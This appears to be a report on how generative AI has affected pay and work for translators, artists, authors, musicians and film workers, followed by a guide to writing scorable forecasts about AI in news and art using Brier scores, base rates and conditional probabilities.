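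Computers were competing with translators long before chatbots. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions where people used Google Translate more and less, and estimated in 2025 that it had led to about 28,000 fewer translators' jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would otherwise have been. Nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT, so translators' recent losses partly continue an older trend.

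Generative AI can lower the price of creative work while raising total spending on it. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied a Chinese site where clients commission pictures, after an image generator unexpectedly leaked online. Prices fell, but clients ordered so many more pictures that total spending rose. This helps artists who can use AI to fill several times as many orders but hurts those who can't or won't, since the price falls for everyone.

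Work in film and television has fallen sharply, but it is hard to say how much AI contributed. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 100,000 people worked in the industry in Los Angeles County at the end of 2024, down from 142,000 two years earlier. In those two years, streaming companies cut spending, writers and actors went on strike, and productions moved abroad for tax breaks. Most of the fall came before AI video was good enough to replace much filming.

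### Settlements, licences and contracts

The largest payment to creative workers so far came from a piracy case, which Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in September 2025. Authors had sued the company for downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement covers about 482,000 books and comes to around $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees. For most trade books, authors and publishers split this equally by default, so the author gets about $1,500, or 15 per cent of the $10,000 that the median full-time author earned from books in 2022.

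Many authors got nothing from Anthropic's settlement over pirated books. The company had downloaded more than 7 million copies. Some were duplicates, and the settlement left out books that nobody had registered with the US Copyright Office in time, including many self-published and foreign ones. The settlement also does not set a price for training AI on books, because the judge had objected only to the pirated copies.

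Record companies have more bargaining power because a few of them own the rights to most popular recordings. Universal, the largest, settled its lawsuit against the song generator Udio in October 2025. Udio stopped letting users download their songs and agreed to build a licensed service. Warner settled with Udio and Suno the following month. Suno agreed to let only paying users download songs, and Warner said its artists could choose whether Suno could use their voices and compositions.

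None of the companies said how much was paid or how they would share the money with musicians. Whether a musician gets a share, and how large it is, will depend largely on their contract with the record company. The download rules may matter more to musicians who are not with a major label, since fewer AI songs will reach streaming services if people can't download them from the site that made them.

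Film and television workers have unions to bargain for them. After a 148-day strike in 2023, American screenwriters won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI and from treating AI text as a writer's work when deciding credit and pay. The actors' contract that year required studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital copy of them for a film. If a studio used the copy for a scene that would have taken the actor three days, it had to pay the actor for three days. Both contracts expired in 2026, so the unions' next negotiations started from these terms.

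Contracts like these pay people who would have been hired anyway. They do less for someone who is never hired because a studio generates the background scenery with AI, and they do nothing for most freelancers. Brookings notes that freelancers have faced legal obstacles to forming unions.

Most writers and artists work under terms set by platforms and copyright law. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text in their books but doesn't tell shoppers. Stock image sites label AI pictures, and Deezer labels AI albums. The US Copyright Office considers AI output protected only where a person has determined enough of its expressive content, so someone who simply asks for a picture can't stop others from copying it. This may eventually help human artists, since a business that wants exclusive rights to a logo has a reason to hire one.

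### How far to trust these findings

Most of the evidence on jobs is about older AI systems. Hui and colleagues' data end in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and Demirci and colleagues' data end a few months later. Both studies show that clients replaced some freelancers with systems much weaker than today's. Today's systems could have caused much larger losses, but these data can't show how much larger, and people may also have found new kinds of work since then.

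Improvement is easiest to see in books. In 2023 AI books got 89 per cent fewer ratings than other books in the eight categories where Reimers and Waldfogel followed individual authors. By 2025 the gap was 78 per cent. It also shrank among books by the same author, and authors who had written more AI books did not do significantly better, so the change is probably due more to better systems than to authors' growing skill in using them. If AI books keep improving, a forecast based on the typical AI book of 2023 will underestimate both their quality and how much they compete with human authors.

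Estimates of how much AI benefits readers have also changed. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel thought AI could eventually raise the value readers get from books by a quarter to a half. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of their work, put the gain at roughly 10 per cent if releases stayed at triple their old level. Their direct estimate for 2025 is now 7 per cent, and the latest summary of the paper, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain only as modest. The estimates changed partly because later versions used better data that could distinguish AI books from others. The revisions also show how much such figures depend on the method, even when the facts about releases stay the same.

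Each study also covers a single kind of market, and often a single company. Hui and colleagues can't see whether a writer who lost jobs on Upwork found clients elsewhere. The number of new books given an ISBN, the standard identifier that publishers use, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, so the increase in books that Reimers and Waldfogel found is mostly on Amazon. The stock image results come from a site that charges one price for everything. On a site where artists set their own prices, people selling AI images could undercut other sellers, and the losses might be worse.

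We can say that AI took some work from illustrators, translators and composers, but not how many of them can no longer make a living from their craft, because nobody has yet followed the same people across all their clients from 2022 to 2026.

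## How should forecasts about AI, news and art be made?

A forecast about AI in news or art should cover only one question, whether that is who can publish, who is heard, who is paid or who sets the terms. It should state a probability, a measure and its present value, the date it falls due, and who will judge whether it came true. Few current forecasts include all of these. The most quoted come from publishers and musicians' organisations, which have money at stake, and people will probably still disagree about whether they were right after the dates have passed.

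### Publishers on search traffic

For *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), the Reuters Institute surveyed 280 editors, chief executives and digital managers in 51 countries. On average, they expected visits from search engines to fall by 43 per cent in three years. About a fifth expected to lose more than 75 per cent, and a few expected to lose less than 20 per cent.

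That forecast has a number and a date but no agreed starting point. Chartbeat's figures show that visits from Google search fell by a third in the year to November 2025. Yet Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports that they were only 21 per cent lower than in May 2023, so they must have risen before they fell. If visits in May 2023 were 100, they were about 118 in November 2024 and 79 in November 2025. The forecast 43 per cent fall would leave 67 if we count from November 2024, but 45 if we count from November 2025.

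The forecast is also less gloomy than it sounds. A fall of 43 per cent over three years is about 17 per cent a year, half the latest rate of a third. If the latest rate continued, publishers would lose 70 per cent of their visits in three years.

Publishers want regulators to make Google pay them, which gives them a reason to predict large losses in public, though they also need to reassure investors. The Reuters Institute's *What should we expect from journalism in 2026?* (2026) notes that its lead author, Nic Newman, also works as a consultant to news companies. His consulting hardly matters for the 43 per cent figure, which is an average of other people's answers.

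Nobody can score what the same executives expected from AI licences. Twenty per cent expected substantial income, 49 per cent a minor contribution and 20 per cent nothing, but the survey put no figure on "substantial". A threshold such as "more than 5 per cent of revenue in 2028" would have made the answers possible to score. A year earlier, *Trends and Predictions 2025* (Newman and Cherubini, 2025) reported that 74 per cent of news leaders were worried about search traffic. That can't be scored either, because a worry doesn't predict a specific outcome.

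### Collecting societies on musicians' income

PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), which CISAC commissioned, forecasts that AI will put 24 per cent of music creators' income at risk by 2028. This is hard to check because the study compares 2028 with a world without generative AI, which nobody can observe. The forecast could be right even if royalties rose every year.

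The study's figures still allow a rough check of its forecast. It puts the loss in 2028 at €4 billion. If that is 24 per cent of what creators would have collected for music without AI, their collections would fall from about €17 billion to about €13 billion. CISAC's members collected roughly €14 billion for music in 2025, so if the forecast is right, CISAC's yearly reports should show a drop by 2028.

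Even those reports need care, because new members can inflate the totals. Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, reports that collections for all art forms rose by 11.3 per cent in 2025 to a record €15.5 billion. But 52 per cent of the increase came from one new member, The Mechanical Licensing Collective in the United States. Without it, growth would have been about 5.4 per cent, slower than in 2023 or 2024. The slowdown may have had nothing to do with AI, since income from television and radio fell. Anyone who plans to use the 2028 total should decide now which members to count.

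One of the study's smaller forecasts is much easier to test, and it looks far too high. PMP Strategy expected AI music to take about 20 per cent of streaming services' revenue by 2028. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that AI tracks still account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, which took part in the study, and that most of those streams are fraudulent. The share would have to grow roughly sevenfold or more in about two years.

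PMP Strategy also expected AI to take 60 per cent of the revenue of music libraries, which sell background tracks for videos and adverts. This forecast is more believable because the libraries' customers mostly want something cheap that fits, but only the libraries have the sales figures to check it.

In CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024), director general Gadi Oron says CISAC commissioned the study to show "the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies". Harteam Moore's *CISAC AI study* (2024), written for the British society PRS for Music, mentions the hope that the study will influence policymakers. These aims are a reason to look for a second opinion, though they don't make the forecast wrong.

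GEMA's *AI and Music*, a forecast for the German and French collecting societies, estimates that 27 per cent of music creators' income will be at risk by 2028. Its agreement with CISAC's forecast adds little evidence, because both societies belong to CISAC and both studies relied partly on interviews with people in the industry.

### Experts and betting sites

People with less at stake have made forecasts too, though few are about news or art. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports forecasts by 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 people with excellent forecasting records. The economists gave a 47 per cent chance that the world in 2030 will most resemble a scenario in which AI can, among other things, write high-quality novels. The same scenario has AI running laboratories with little supervision and robots doing basic housework, so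 readers can infer very little about novels from the 47 per cent.

Jobs can change much more slowly than technology. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* quotes the forecaster Patrick Molgaard on photo developers, whose number took five years to halve after 2010, although their work was already practically obsolete. Metaculus, which combines many people's forecasts, predicts that the American occupations most exposed to AI will shrink by 17.2 per cent by 2035.

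The deadline for one forecast about creative jobs has already passed. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, users forecast whether American employment in four writing and design occupations would fall by at least 5 per cent between May 2023 and May 2025 (*Will 5%+ of writers and designers lose their jobs*). In the first year it rose by 0.46 per cent. The number of writers and authors fell by 3.3 per cent, but growth in the three design occupations, including interior design, more than made up for it.

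Manifold's *Will 5%+ of writers and designers lose their jobs by 2028?* extends the question's deadline by three years and stood at 61 per cent. Both versions use official statistics that leave out the self-employed, so a freelance illustrator who lost every client would not affect the result.

Bryan Walsh, quoted in Improve the News Foundation's *Will a publicly identified AI-generated song chart on the Billboard Hot 100* (2026), gave a 60 per cent chance that a wholly AI-generated song would top the main American singles chart by 31 December 2026. *No fully AI-generated song will reach #1 on the Billboard Hot 100*, a post on a personal website, gave a 75 per cent chance that none would by that date.

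The post counts a hit as an AI song only if someone credible has disclosed that AI made the vocals, the lyrics and the music. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a new song with AI-generated vocals be streamed over 10 million*, a question about Spotify that fell due in June 2024, accepted any new song whose main vocals came from AI. A song with AI vocals and human lyrics could therefore count for the RAND question but not for the post.

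| Forecast | Due | Forecaster's stake | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News executives: search visits down 43% | Around the end of 2028 | Want payment from Google | Yes, with an agreed starting month |
| CISAC: 24% of music income at risk | 2028 | Wants stronger copyright rules | Only indirectly |
| CISAC: AI takes 20% of streaming revenue | 2028 | Same | Yes, if streaming services publish figures |
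| Economists: AI writes high-quality novels, among other things | 2030 | Little or none | Barely, because it combines many claims |
| Manifold: 61% chance of a 5% fall in writing and design jobs | May 2028 | Play money | Yes, but it misses freelancers |
| Walsh: 60% chance of an AI number one | 31 December 2026 | Reputation | Yes, once "wholly" has a definition |

### Scoring each claim separately

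The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose someone in 2004 gave an 80 per cent chance that many more people would publish news online, and an 80 per cent chance that they would share widely in the income. The forecast about publishing came true and scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The forecast about income did not, and scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The average is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from giving both a 50 per cent chance. Someone who gave 80 per cent to wider publishing but 20 per cent to shared income would have averaged 0.04.

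If two people with different expectations had both said only that the internet would democratise news, nobody could have told their views apart. The combined claims in the 2004 expert survey also obscured differences between respondents' views. Pew Research Center notes that many respondents expected the internet to enlarge people's social networks but doubted that this would increase trust in society, and a single answer couldn't record both views.

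The Brier score also discourages exaggeration. If someone thinks an event is 70 per cent likely and says so, they can expect to score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they say 95 per cent to get more attention, they can expect about 0.27, which is worse. Ross Dawson, who predicted a date for the end of American newspapers partly to provoke their executives, faced no such penalty.

A single result proves little, however. If no AI song tops the chart by the end of December, Walsh scores 0.36 and the blog post scores 0.06. If one does, the scores are 0.16 and 0.56. Either result could be luck, so a fair comparison of two forecasters takes dozens of questions. Both need to have answered the same ones, since anyone can get a good score by forecasting things that are nearly certain.

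### "AI will democratise journalism", rewritten

The claim that AI will democratise journalism has no deadline and could mean at least four things. The table restates it as four forecasts about the United States and Britain, where the outcomes can be measured.

| Question | Forecast | Present value | Date | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can publish | Medill counts at least 110 new local news outlets in a year | 75 (2026) | Medill's 2029 report | Medill's researchers |
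| Who is heard | At least 25% of Americans surveyed say creators meet most or all of their news needs | 15% (2026) | 2029 Digital News Report | Reuters Institute |
| Who is paid | Official statistics count at least 46,000 employed American journalists | Nearly 42,000 (2024) | Figures for 2029 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Who sets the terms | Britain's competition regulator has ordered Google to pay publishers, or to bargain over payment, for work used in AI answers | Publishers can opt out, but Google need not pay | 31 December 2029 | Three people whom both sides appoint by January 2027 |

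An optimist now has to give four probabilities, which should probably not all be the same. The thresholds are far enough from today's values that ordinary survey variation wouldn't reach them.

Each measure has weaknesses. Medill counts only local outlets, so it would miss Velora Cycling, a specialist site described in the Reuters Institute survey report. One former magazine editor runs it, using AI to draft stories, choose pictures and help check facts. The question about creators does not distinguish a former television anchor from the retired teacher. The job figures leave out self-employed people, who would include many of the new journalists AI makes possible. An optimist could fairly object to that omission, but should do so now rather than in 2029.

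The four forecasts also leave out causes. If Medill counts 110 new outlets in 2029, the reason may be foundation funding. Measuring AI's effect would require a comparison, such as whether new outlets that rely heavily on AI survive longer than the rest.

The forecast about Google needs a panel of judges because no statistic can determine what counts as an order to bargain. Naming the judges early is important, since Carr and Benkler agreed to have judges but never chose any.

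Judges make mistakes too. If a forecaster thinks an event is 20 per cent likely and expects the panel to rule wrongly one time in ten, the chance that the panel says it happened is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 per cent. If the forecaster reports 26 per cent, readers may think the forecaster believes the event itself is 26 per cent likely.

It also helps to name a substitute in case a source disappears, as Alexa's web rankings did. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* copies a Forecasting Research Institute question whose answer will come from a St. Louis Fed study or a similar study that an appointed panel selects.

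Recent trends are a starting point for the probabilities. Medill has counted roughly 70 new outlets a year since 2022, even as AI tools improved enormously, so 110 would be a sharp break. Journalists' jobs have been falling for years, and 67 per cent of the executives in the Reuters Institute survey said that AI had not saved them any jobs, so the technology has not had much effect in either direction. A probability above about 25 per cent for either forecast needs a reason that did not already apply over the past four years.

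### Which past cases count?

A forecaster can also use the base rate, which is how often something similar has happened before, but social networks are only one case. A rule of thumb for so little evidence, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to add one to the number of times something happened, add two to the number of cases, and divide the first by the second. Social networks ended with a few companies setting the terms, so by this rule the chance that AI will too is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67 per cent, which is only a little better than a guess.

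In *The Master Switch* (2010), Columbia law professor Tim Wu argues that American information industries tend to go through a "Cycle" in which an open period ends with a few companies in control. After Alexander Graham Bell's main telephone patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent companies and farmers' cooperatives set up their own lines, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. AT&T bought many of these competitors, kept others off its long-distance network, and became a monopoly.

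In film, small producers defied a group of patent owners led by Thomas Edison and moved to California. By the 1930s the most successful of them had become studios that owned the best cinemas and decided what was shown there. Radio closed to small broadcasters faster, within about a decade of the first amateur broadcasts.

Carr used Wu's book to support his side of the bet with Benkler, and its cases strengthen that side. Telephones, film, radio and social networks all went from open to closed, and from four out of four, Laplace's rule gives an 83 per cent chance that the next industry will do the same.

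But Wu was writing about how information empires arise, so he chose industries that had produced one. Wikipedia, by contrast, has stayed open for 25 years. People who commented on Carr's post also pointed to Craigslist and to WordPress, blogging software that anyone may copy and change. Craigslist is a poor example because one company sets its rules. Email is better because anyone can still run a mail server, although Google and Microsoft now handle much of the mail. Adding Wikipedia, WordPress and email means that four of seven industries closed, which lowers the estimate to 56 per cent.

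The estimate therefore depends heavily on who picks the cases, and comparing the cases that closed with those that stayed open is more useful. AT&T had the long-distance lines, the studios had the cinemas, and a few broadcasters had the best frequencies, all of which newcomers needed and couldn't copy. Anyone unhappy with WordPress can copy its code and start again. AI tools that people can run on their own machines are more like WordPress, while AI answers inside Google's search page are more like the cinemas, so a forecaster should give AI search a higher chance of closure than song generators.

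The industries Wu describes also reopened. In 1948 the US Supreme Court ruled against the film studios, which then had to sell their cinemas, and in 1984 the government broke up AT&T. Anyone who predicts that a few companies will control AI should give a date, because otherwise they could count both a closure and a later reopening in their favour.

### Forecasts that depend on laws and companies

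Those court rulings point to an objection to making such forecasts at all. Governments and companies decide who gains from a technology, and nobody can work out their decisions from past trends. Björn Ulvaeus, the Abba songwriter and president of CISAC, made a similar point when the 24 per cent forecast came out, saying that policymakers' choices would largely determine whether AI helped or harmed creators.

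The objection is right about single forecasts. In 2016 nobody could have predicted from trends in publishers' traffic that Facebook would demote news in 2018 or that Meta would remove it from Canada. But people can forecast what will happen if a law passes and if it doesn't.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its economists to forecast the effects of six policies and the chance that each would be introduced. They expected that, if AI progressed rapidly, a programme to retrain workers would raise the share of Americans in the labour force by one percentage point by 2030. They put the chance of the government introducing it at only 10 per cent.

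The same method would work for news. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Britain will order Google to pay publishers. The forecaster also thinks the typical local paper has a 50 per cent chance of earning at least 5 per cent of its revenue from AI companies in 2030 if Britain does so, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 per cent.

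Another forecaster might also arrive at 22 per cent by thinking that the order is likely but won't achieve much. The two forecasters disagree about how likely the order is and how much it would achieve, but only their separate numbers show this. Once the regulator has decided, a judge can score the forecast made for that decision and drop the other.

Dropping half of the forecasts means that nobody will ever score any frightening claims campaigners make about a law that never passes. People can also draw the wrong conclusion about cause from the numbers. Governments may be more likely to order payments when newspapers are already collapsing, so papers could do worse in the years after such an order even if the money helped them.

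A forecast should also define its conditions. PMP Strategy's estimate applies only in "an unchanged regulatory framework". Since then, Britain has ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI answers, and record companies have signed deals with Suno and Udio. If musicians' income holds up in 2028, CISAC could say that the framework had changed. CISAC was campaigning for such a change, and the more it succeeds, the harder the forecast will be to score.

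Forecasters can't name a company that doesn't exist yet, but they can describe the position a company might come to hold. In 2004, hardly anyone had heard of Facebook, and no social network supplied close to a third of publishers' referral traffic. Someone could still have forecast that if one company came to supply more than a third, at least half of those visits would disappear within ten years. Facebook passed that level by 2015, and by 2024 it was sending news sites less than half as many visits as in 2018.
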